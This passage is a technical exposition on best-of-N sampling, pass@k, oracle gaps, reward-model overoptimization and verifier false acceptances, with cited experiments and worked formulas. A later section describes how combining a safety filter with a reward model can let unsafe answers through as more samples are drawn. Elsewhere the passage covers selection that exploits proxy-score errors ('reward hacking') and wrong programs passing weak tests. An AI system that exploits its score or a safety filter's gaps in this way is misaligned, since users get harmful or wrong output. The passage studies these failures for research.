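In the translation experiments, exact search accounted for every possible translation, so a bad result had to come from the score. Exact search is rarely possible for pages of reasoning or computer code. Best-of-N compares only the answers a model happens to generate, and if none of them is right, even a perfect scoring function will return a wrong one. A failure that persists as N grows may therefore come from a proposal limit rather than the score, meaning the model is so unlikely to generate a good answer that no practical number of samples would include one. Fixing an objective failure requires a better score, while overcoming a proposal limit requires a different model, a different prompt or more information.

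### The chance that at least one sample is correct

Let q be the item success probability, the chance that one independent attempt at a given question is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Attempts (k) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.001 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.010 | 0 |
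| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 0.632 | 0 |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0 |

If each attempt has a probability q = 0.001 of being correct, a hundred attempts will all fail about nine times in ten, just as they would if q were 0. No number of failures can show that q is exactly zero. After k failures and no successes, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on q is about 3/k, because (1 − 3/k)^k is roughly 0.05. That limit is 0.03 after 100 failures and 0.0003 after 10,000. If q is at the limit, another k attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of producing a correct answer, which would show that q is above zero.

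Benchmarks usually report pass@k averaged over many questions, and this average depends on how q, the chance that a single attempt is correct, varies between them. Suppose one model has q = 0.1 on every question, while another has q = 0.2 on half of them and zero on the rest. Both score 10 per cent with one attempt, but with a hundred attempts the first solves nearly every question and the second solves about half. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average approaches the share of questions with q above zero as k grows. The paper warns that a plateau at some finite k does not measure that share, since questions with a very small q may need many more attempts.

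Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured average pass@k, which they call coverage, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. To estimate pass@k, they generated N attempts, counted the correct ones, and calculated the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one correct attempt. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Estimating pass@2 directly from the observed success rate gives 1 − (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.44, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

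On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent of problems with one attempt each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. Eight Pythia models solved none even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code. But on the MATH benchmark, a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27 to 57 per cent. The MATH check covered only the final answer, so lucky guesses and other false acceptances can inflate pass@k.

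### Choosing with hindsight

An oracle is a hypothetical selector that consults the answer key and picks the best candidate after the fact. It succeeds whenever the pool contains a correct answer, so its accuracy equals pass@k and no selector limited to the same candidates can do better. Comparing a real selector with the oracle splits the failure rate into two parts:

failure rate = (1 − oracle accuracy) + (oracle accuracy − selector accuracy)

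The part in the left-hand brackets comes from questions where the model generated no correct candidate. The rest comes from questions where the model generated a correct candidate but the selector chose an incorrect one.

This separates the trap question from the long-shot question, even though their opposite changes cancelled out in the average budget curve. With 100 samples, the pool almost certainly contains the trap question's correct answer, but the system returns it only 37 per cent of the time, so nearly all the failures are wrong selections. On the long-shot question, the system returns the correct answer whenever it is in the pool, so every failure is a missing candidate.

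Under best-of-N, a wrong selection is an objective failure. A missing candidate is harder to interpret because no correct answer was scored. If the engineer has a reference answer, Ng's test can help by comparing its score with the output's. If the output scores at least as high as the reference, generating the reference would not have fixed the failure. If the reference scores higher, the system failed only because it didn't generate that answer, and q determines whether a practical compute budget would produce it.

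Whether a pool of candidates yields the right answer can depend on how the answer is selected. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) generated 200 solutions to a competition mathematics problem with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only one gave the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave 1, which a majority vote would return. When the model graded the solutions itself, the correct one scored 98 per cent and the best wrong answer 76 per cent. A random half of the pool would have omitted the correct solution half the time, so whether a correct candidate is missing can depend on luck as well as on the budget.

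More sampling can also correct a wrong selection. Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions where the pool contained at least one correct answer, self-grading became more accurate as the pool grew, even though there were more wrong answers to reject. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is well argued and therefore easier to verify.

### How large the gap is

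Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9 per cent at 100 samples to 98.44 per cent at 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy after selection by majority voting or a reward model rose at most from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. Almost all the remaining failures at 10,000 samples were therefore wrong selections. Someone who saw only the accuracy after selection might have concluded that the model could not solve those problems.

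More recent experiments with stronger selectors show a different balance. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano make eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks scored by hidden tests. Their selector uses language models to reject bad candidates and then compare the rest in pairs. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) chose among five programs per problem on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using either the tests supplied with the problem or model-generated tests. The SWE-bench and MATH figures below are from Sunkaraneni and colleagues, and the LiveCodeBench figures from Hu.

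| Benchmark and selector | One attempt | Selector | Oracle | No correct candidate | Wrong selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, language models | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| MATH (harder levels), language models | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, supplied tests | 72.3% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 3.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, generated tests | 72.3% | 75.0% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 9.0% |

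On SWE-bench Verified, the selector failed on 118 tasks, and 105 of these had no correct candidate. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised the oracle's accuracy only to 79.2 per cent, a gain of one task. For any single task, 16 failures are compatible with a chance of success per attempt, q, of about 0.17. But if q were that high on all 105 tasks, eight more attempts should have solved about 80 of them. Most of these tasks must therefore have a much smaller q, though the experiment can't show that it is zero.

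Changing the selector while keeping the candidate pool fixed complements the budget test. Sunkaraneni and colleagues took a pool of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and let the model comparing them consult the software repository. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent. Since the candidates were the same, the improvement had to come from selection.

When the oracle gap is small, no selector can gain much. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu found that the oracle beat the first answer by only 3.03 percentage points, because all five answers were identical in 87.5 per cent of pools. Letting a model from the same family choose the answer lowered accuracy by 1.68 points. On LiveCodeBench, where the gap was larger, the same kind of selector fixed 199 wrong first answers but replaced 98 correct ones with wrong ones.

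Enlarging the pool can also make a score less reliable. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, Novosad (2026) studied a speech recogniser whose standard output had a word error rate of 6.02 per cent. Choosing the best transcript every time would have lowered this to 4.44 per cent with 16 candidates and 3.53 per cent with 128. But the correlation between the recogniser's score and the error rate weakened from −0.57 with four candidates to −0.27 with 128. With 16 candidates, none of eleven scores based on the recogniser's own signals significantly improved on the standard output. Using a separate language model to help choose among 128 candidates lowered the error rate on another test set from 5.96 to 5.42 per cent, so at least some of the failures came from the score rather than from missing candidates.

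### When the oracle picks lucky results

A written solution stays right or wrong, but the same robot action can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so an oracle that picks whatever did best selects partly for luck. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) measured this effect when choosing between five versions of a model, trained identically except for the random seed. Each version answered each of 240 geometry problems 16 times, and a problem counted as covered if a version got it right at least 10 per cent of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem afterwards seemed to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points over the best single version. When the researchers shuffled the recorded results among the versions, which removed any real advantage, the apparent gain was still 9.6 points.

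Robot planning raises the same difficulty. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audits Cosmos Policy, a world action model that generates a robot's actions and predicts what will happen and how well it will go. The audit used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, and required any claimed benefit from extra compute to pass three gates.

1. **Usable signal.** The candidate actions must lead to different outcomes, so that a selector has something to gain.
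2. **Statistical power.** The planned experiment must be large enough to detect the effect. If it is not, the researchers do not run it and leave the question open.
3. **Reliable measurement.** The simulator must keep working correctly as the amount of computation changes.

At each of 263 saved states, the researchers tried each of eight candidate actions twice, letting a fixed policy finish the task each time. Choosing by the model's own value estimate did 1.66 percentage points worse than choosing at random. The oracle did 1.40 points better than random, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to 3.40, calculated by resampling whole episodes. Taking the best results without correcting for luck would have given an apparent gain of 7.1 points.

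All eight candidates had the same outcome in 82 per cent of the states. This includes states where all eight succeeded, so it does not measure how often good actions were missing. The candidates in these states were not unusually similar, which suggests that different movements often led to the same result. In 20 states, one candidate succeeded both times while another failed both times, but chance would produce about 15 such states. The score was poor, but on this evidence even a perfect score could have gained little from the same candidates.

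A separate experiment on allocating compute did not pass the power gate, so Liu and colleagues did not run it in full. While running checks for the last gate, they found a simulator fault that silently corrupted the images the robot received. It affected 0.67 per cent of episodes in ordinary use and none of 40 episodes in simple best-of-eight sampling, but up to 65 per cent in one planning set-up that used much more compute. An experimenter who raised the budget in that set-up could have mistaken the fault for overoptimization. The audit covers only one model in one simulator, but the risk applies to any budget test in which extra compute also changes the measurement.

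### Missing evidence in search agents

A web-search agent can fail because it never finds the right page, or because it finds the page and still gives the wrong answer. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) studied 1,243 failed runs from eight agents, all with the same search and page-visiting tools. Annotators assigned each run one root cause. In 22.8 per cent of the runs, it was a search coverage gap, meaning the agent never looked for or inspected the evidence it needed. The largest category, at 27.2 per cent, was candidate mismanagement, such as settling on an answer too early or failing to compare several candidates. In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

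The agents' median number of tool calls per failed run ranged from 5 to 75. Coverage gaps made up a smaller share of failures for agents that made more calls (r = −0.88). The share was 29 to 33 per cent for the agents that made the fewest calls and 16 to 19 per cent for those that made the most. Among the agents that made the most calls, more than half the failures came from candidate mismanagement or from constraint neglect, in which the agent accepts an answer that violates a condition in the question.

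This suggests that finding evidence matters less, and using it matters more, as an agent's search budget grows. But the comparison is across eight agents that also differ in size and training, not one agent at different budgets. It also uses shares of failures, so candidate mismanagement could take a larger share only because coverage gaps became rarer.

Liang and colleagues also tried to repair failed runs on a separate benchmark. Restarting from the original question fixed 9.4 per cent of failures by one agent, Kimi-K2.6. Resuming from the step where the run went wrong, with specific advice from GPT-5.5 on what to do differently, fixed 17.4 per cent. A generic instruction to reconsider, given at that step, fixed only 5.6 per cent. The specific advice probably helped by changing what the agent proposed next, which a fresh attempt leaves to chance.

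### Failures that resist retrying

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, compared retrying with other ways of repairing a failure. They gave small language models ten attempts at each problem in code, school mathematics and graduate-level science, and analysed 1,423 problems with at least one failed attempt. Besides retrying, they tried making one point in the reasoning more random. They also tried mixing in predictions from a version of the model saved before its training for reasoning, at a selected position, at a random position or throughout.

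Retrying was enough for 43 per cent of the problems. For another 37.1 per cent, retrying failed at least half the time and some other intervention had a success rate at least five percentage points higher. None of the interventions tested worked for the remaining 20 per cent.

Not all of the 37.1 per cent are proposal limits. Retrying still succeeded in 16.3 per cent of attempts on these problems, so a larger budget would solve many of them. The 37.1 per cent figure may also be too high, because picking the best of four interventions after the fact favours lucky results, as it did in the experiment by Cakiroglu and colleagues.

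Islah and colleagues argue that some failures resist retrying because resampling cannot change which token the model ranks first. A model gives each possible next token x a number z(x), called a logit, and draws x with probability proportional to e^(z(x)/T). The temperature T controls how random the draw is. For two tokens a and b,

p(a) / p(b) = e^((z(a) − z(b))/T)

If a has the higher logit, this ratio is above one at every positive temperature. Raising the temperature brings the ratio closer to one but never makes b more likely than a, and sampling again at the same temperature does not change the probabilities at that point.

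Sampling can still pick b, so the model can reach the right answer even when it ranks the wrong token first. If a's logit is 2 higher than b's and no other token matters, b comes up about 12 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. But if a correct solution needs the lower-ranked token at five separate points, with the same odds each time, the chance falls to about one in 40,000. Several moderate preferences for the wrong token can therefore together cause a proposal limit.

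Mixing logits from two models can reverse the order of two tokens. Suppose token a's logit is 1 higher than token b's in the current model but 3 lower in its earlier version. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, b's logit is 0.2 higher in the mixture. Such reversals may not explain most of the repairs. Only a minority of the repaired problems met the condition for a reversal at the position the researchers had selected, and mixing at a random position worked about as well overall.

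Sorting failures only into search failures and objective failures would misclassify some of these problems. An attempt counted as a success if it reached the correct answer, so selection was perfect and could not have rejected a good candidate. A fifth of the problems still went unsolved under every intervention, and improving the selection score would not have helped with them. Some may have a q too small for the limited number of attempts to produce a correct answer, and others may need a different model.

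Whether an error counts as a search failure or an objective failure also depends on which scoring function the experimenter means. In machine translation, the model's own probability is the score, so ranking a wrong output first is an objective failure. In best-of-N with a separate reward model, the generator's preference for a wrong output affects which candidates appear, and improving the reward model will not add missing candidates.

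## Best-of-N selection with an imperfect reward model

Even when a pool of candidates contains a good answer, best-of-N relies on the reward model to choose it. The benefit of a larger pool therefore depends on how strongly best-of-N selects for high reward scores and on where the reward model is wrong.

We can measure how strongly best-of-N selects by the percentile of the answer it picks, meaning the share of the base model's answers that score lower. If no two answers have the same score, a single random answer is equally likely to have any percentile from 0 to 1. The best of N answers falls below percentile u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Its average percentile is therefore N/(N + 1), or about 0.91 for ten samples and 0.999 for a thousand.

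Researchers usually measure this selection pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers the system returns and the base model's own answers. Best-of-N makes an answer at percentile u more likely by a factor of N × u^(N−1), and the divergence is the average natural logarithm of that factor over the returned answers. Since log u averages −1/N over those answers,

KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

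The formula gives a divergence of 1.40 at ten samples, 3.62 at a hundred and 5.91 at a thousand, so each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, which can exceed the real divergence when individual answers have substantial probability. On the long-shot question, for example, a system that always returned the correct answer would make that answer 100 times as likely as before, so the divergence cannot exceed log 100, or 4.61, however large N becomes.

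### The overoptimization curve

The divergence measures how far selection has moved the outputs, but not whether they have improved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the gold-standard model and treated its score as the true objective.

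Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then generated N responses to each prompt, a proxy selected one, and the gold model scored it. As N grew, the proxy's score kept rising but the gold score rose and then fell, which Gao and colleagues called overoptimization.

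With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and R is measured from the score of a random response. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they lost less to overoptimization. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

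The formula also implies that the gold score declines slowly under best-of-N, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and is still 1.16 at 60,000, a drop of 7 per cent for 43 times the compute. An experimenter with a modest number of prompts could easily mistake this decline for a plateau.

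Training a proxy on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence when a language model five times larger wrote the responses. The experiment treats the gold model's ratings as the true objective, so it leaves out any difference between those ratings and what people want.

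In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and focused on the amount of training data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) and tested values of N up to 8,192.

Their theory, which treats true rewards as independent normal draws, gives two limits on how far selection can raise the true reward. With K as the KL divergence, s as the standard deviation of the true reward and p as the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

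s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit depends on how strongly the system selects, and the second on how much information the comparisons provide about which responses are good. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further selection cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization.

In the experiments, the highest gold score along each curve grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The pattern held for all three proxy sizes and after the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the data about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

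Yano and colleagues found that only some newer reward models produce a decline within the range of N that researchers test.

### Noise alone does not turn the curve down

Random error in the score is not enough to produce overoptimization. Suppose the true reward V of a random answer follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is S = V + E, where the error E is independent of V and normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Let m_N be the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws.

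1. The score has variance 1 + σ², so the highest of N scores averages m_N × √(1 + σ²).
2. Among answers with score s, the average true reward is s/(1 + σ²), because a high score reflects V and E in proportion to their variances.
3. The expected true reward of the selected answer is therefore m_N × √(1 + σ²)/(1 + σ²), which equals m_N/√(1 + σ²).

Since m_N never stops growing, the expected true reward keeps rising with N however noisy the score is.

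| Samples (N) | Perfect score (σ = 0) | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |

With σ = 1, half the variance in the score is error, and at every N the system loses 29 per cent of the gain that a perfect score would give. Its budget curve still looks like that of a system that only needs more compute. Gao and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and concluded that noise of this kind could not explain the decline they had measured. They attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

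The result depends on the error being normal, because a normal distribution rarely produces extreme values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. It analyses a system that accepts only answers above a score threshold; best-of-N behaves similarly when N is large. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted answers returns to that of a random answer as the threshold rises. This happens because the highest scores go to answers with huge errors, and those answers are no better than average.

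An exaggerated example shows the effect on a budget curve. Suppose the score is exact for 999 answers in 1,000 but includes a huge random error, unrelated to quality, for the other one. If the pool contains any answers with this error, the system selects one of them, and its expected true reward is 0. Otherwise the system selects the best answer. The expected true reward is therefore 0.999^N × m_N, which is 1.52 at ten samples, 2.27 at a hundred, 1.19 at a thousand and almost exactly 0 at ten thousand. This score does much better than the noisy score with σ = 1 at a hundred samples, but much worse at a thousand.

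Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. One of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. A sample of that size can't rule out rarer errors, but the researchers suspect that dependence between the error and the true reward, rather than heavy tails, caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

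In one example, the score is exact for answers whose true reward V is above 1 or below −1, but has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the ordinary answers in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. Even so, almost all of the highest scores belong to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so the true reward of the selected answer can't settle above 1 as N grows. If the error were normal and independent of V, that reward would grow without limit.

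If the true reward and the score are jointly normal with correlation r, the expected true reward of the best of N is r × m_N. Independent noise gives r = 1/√(1 + σ²), which is always positive, but r becomes negative if the error has a strong enough negative correlation with the true reward. For example, an error with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.8 with V gives r = −0.45. The expected true reward then falls with every extra sample, reaching −0.69 at ten samples and −1.45 at a thousand. A single correlation can't make the expected true reward rise and then fall as N grows. That requires a score that is informative about ordinary answers but misleading about the highest-scoring ones.

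### Which curves are possible

Khalaf and colleagues describe this relation with a function r(u), the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the score. The best-of-N curve is the average of r(u) weighted by N × u^(N−1), and this weight shifts towards the top percentiles as N grows. On the trap question, r(u) is 0 for the lowest 70 per cent of the ranking, 1 for the next 29 per cent and 0 for the top 1 per cent. The weighted average is therefore 0.99^N − 0.70^N, the success rate found earlier.

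The paper connects the four possible shapes to the slope of r(u) at the two ends of the ranking. If r(u) rises at both ends, the true reward improves throughout, and if it falls at both, the true reward declines throughout. If r(u) rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the true reward rises and then falls, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking. They call the reverse, a fall followed by a rise, reward grokking.

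They define the hacking threshold as the value of N beyond which the true reward declines, and find it by solving for where the slope of the best-of-N curve is zero. On the trap question this happens at N = 10.3, consistent with the peak at ten samples. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward, so someone has to measure the true objective once to calibrate it.

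The paper states that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. That is correct if r(u) changes direction no more than once, but not in general. Suppose the correct answers are those between the 30th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1 per cent. The success rate is then

0.90^N − 0.30^N + 1 − 0.999^N

This is 0.60 at one sample, 0.72 at two, 0.05 at 45 and 0.63 at a thousand, and it approaches 1 as N grows further. A budget test that ended at 45 samples would correctly show that the score ranks some wrong answers above correct ones, but would wrongly suggest that more search could only do harm.

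Khalaf and colleagues also trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed. They used each proxy to choose from as many as 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of responses grew. With others, selection always gave a lower true reward than picking a response at random. In a separate test, they constructed a score that was accurate for 95 per cent of responses but reversed its relation to the true reward in the top 5 per cent. From around 50 samples onwards, choosing less greedily gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

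### Coverage and cautious selection

Huang and colleagues asked how much true reward best-of-N can lose if all one knows about the reward model is its average error. Let ε be its root-mean-square error over the base model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let C be the coverage coefficient, which is large when the base model rarely produces the good answers. If there is one good answer and it has probability q, then C = 1/q. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the good answers is at most about

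C/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a rare answer with a large error, even if the average error is small. For example, an error of 1 on one answer in a million gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.001, but a million samples would probably include that answer.

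With C = 100, as on the long-shot question, and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.13 at 1,000 samples, 0.11 at 10,000 and 0.32 at 100,000. These are worst-case figures. Huang and colleagues constructed problems on which best-of-N loses about this much at large N, but it will do better when the reward model's errors are harmless. Wahi gives the simplest example, a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer and so ranks them perfectly.

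Even with the best choice of N and good coverage, best-of-N has a worst-case shortfall of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method has a shortfall of about ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, again leaving out constants. Best-of-N has only one setting, N, and raising it to find better answers also makes the selection greedier.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two.

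1. Draw N answers and use their scores to calculate a cutoff.
2. Draw more answers and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or a random one if none is accepted.

A separate setting controls how strongly the selection favors high scores, which prevents a rare answer with an inflated score from dominating as the number of samples grows. The guarantee on the true reward does not weaken with more samples. Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell. Under the cautious method, accuracy did not fall and the reward model's score stopped rising.

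This complicates the budget test. Best-of-N and cautious selection used the same reward model with the same errors, but performance declined only under best-of-N, so a curve that levels off under cautious selection is poor evidence that the score is sound. An experimenter who wants to test the score should use ordinary best-of-N, even if the finished product will use a safer method.

### A reward model combined with a safety filter

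Many systems use two learned models, one to remove unsafe answers and another to choose the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies how errors in the two models combine. It uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

Best-of-N selection returns an unsafe answer when the filter misses it and the reward model scores it above every other remaining candidate. If the unsafe answers that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail of reward scores than the safe ones, the probability of returning an unsafe answer approaches 1 as N grows. In a simulation, 1 per cent of all candidates were unsafe but passed the filter, and the reward model's errors on them were five times as large as on safe candidates. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose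 from 2.3 per cent at one sample to 99.96 per cent at 8,192 samples.

The experiments with language models show a much smaller effect. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and generated 256 responses to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, one of two reward models chose one of those that passed, and the HarmBench classifier judged whether the chosen response was safe. The table shows the percentage of chosen responses the classifier judged unsafe at 256 samples, split by whether the filtered pool contained a safe alternative.

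| Reward model | Unsafe, total | No safe alternative | Unsafe response outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

With one sample there is nothing to rank, so 9.1 per cent of returned responses were unsafe with either reward model. Compared with that rate, more search made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork, the newer model. The responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were identical, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the responses.

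An engineer who saw the failure rate rise with Beaver could improve the filter, to remove more unsafe responses from the pool, or the reward model, to select them less often. Cautious selection does not always help. With Skywork, a version of Huang and colleagues' method returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, more than ordinary best-of-N, because it lost some of the benefit of a reward model that mostly scored safe responses higher.

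### What each shape says about the score

If true reward falls as N increases while the score rises, that is strong evidence that the score is faulty. Increasing N moves the selected answer towards higher score percentiles. If average true reward never decreased as the percentile rose, increasing N could not lower the selected answer's average true reward. A real decline therefore means that answers with higher scores are worse on average somewhere in the ranking. This inference assumes independent samples, an accurate outside judge and a decline larger than chance would produce. Checking that the average top score is not falling also helps, since a fall would point to a fault in the experiment.

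A decline in answer quality from the first extra sample usually means that the reward model's score misjudges common answers, while a rise before the decline suggests rarer errors, as in the two curves that Wahi computed. Changing N will not correct the score in either case, although stopping at the peak limits the damage. Quality can also recover later, so a decline does not prove that every larger N would be worse.

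A rise in true reward as N grows does not show that the score is accurate. True reward rises at every N when the score contains independent normal noise, and it can rise over a wide range of N before rare errors dominate the selection. The gap between the score and the true reward is not a reliable test either. In the noise example with σ = 1, the winning score at a thousand samples averages 4.58 while the true reward averages 2.29. Halving every score would make the two averages equal without changing which sample is selected.

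Comparing the results with the oracle's on the same candidates is more informative. In that example, the oracle would obtain a true reward of 3.24 from pools of a thousand, which is 0.95 more on average than choosing by the noisy score. This gap comes from objective failures, even though the curve is still rising.

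## Verifier errors that imitate either kind of failure

A reward model gives graded scores, but many systems use a verifier that only accepts or rejects, and sample answers until it accepts one. A proof checker should never accept a wrong proof, but test suites, answer keys and language models acting as judges sometimes accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Either error can occur in the verifier that chooses a system's output or in the separate check that grades the experiment.

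### The ceiling on resampling

As before, q is the chance that one attempt at a question is correct. Let T be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The attempts are independent, and the system returns the first answer the verifier accepts.

1. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability qT, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − q)F. Call the sum of the two s.
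2. The system returns a correct answer on attempt j if the verifier rejects the first j − 1 attempts and attempt j is both correct and accepted. This has probability (1 − s)^(j−1) × qT.
3. Adding these probabilities for the first N attempts gives a success rate of (qT/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor qT/s does not depend on N, so the success rate can never exceed

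qT / (qT + (1 − q)F)

With T = 1 and F = 0.05, this ceiling is about 0.95 for a question with q = 0.5 but only 0.17 for one with q = 0.01. More attempts can't raise it, because an answer that passes on the hundredth attempt at a question is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first.

The table applies the formula to the long-shot question, whose correct answer has probability 0.01.

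| Attempts (N) | Verifier accepts an answer | Returned answer is correct | Correct if F were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.459 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.168 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 0.168 | over 0.999 |

If an engineer counted every accepted answer as a success, the problem would look like a search failure that a hundred attempts had fixed. An accurate outside judge would show the success rate levelling off at 0.168. The remaining failures are objective failures, because the verifier accepts the wrong answers just as it accepts the right one. At ten attempts, however, the success rate is still close to that of a verifier with no false acceptances. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the difference is never more than N × F, so a test with a small budget may not reveal the ceiling.

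False acceptances accumulate when an agent works in steps and retries each step until it passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that if every accepted step has the same chance e of being wrong, a chain of n steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. Allowing more retries per step doesn't lower this probability. At q = 0.5 in the example above, e is about 0.048, and a chain of 20 steps contains an error 62 per cent of the time.

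A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used precision to predict how much resampling would improve accuracy for 144 pairings of a solver model with a verifier model. They allowed up to ten attempts per problem, and the predictions matched the measured gains more closely at ten attempts than at three.

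But precision measured over a whole benchmark can be far too optimistic, because most of the accepted answers come from easy questions. Suppose half the questions have q = 0.5 and half have q = 0.01, again with T = 1 and F = 0.05. With one attempt per question, 87 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every question ends in an accepted answer, including the hard ones, and only 56 per cent of the accepted answers are correct.

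### Why late acceptances are less reliable

In this mixture, 13 per cent of the answers that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 82 per cent of those that pass on the tenth. The share rises because nearly all the easy questions already have an accepted answer by the tenth attempt, not because the verifier gets worse.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, documented the effect with coding models of that time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, as the verifier, and stricter versions with many additional hidden tests as the outside judge. One faulty program, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. For some weaker models,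 accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of resampling could have raised those models to GPT-4o's accuracy.

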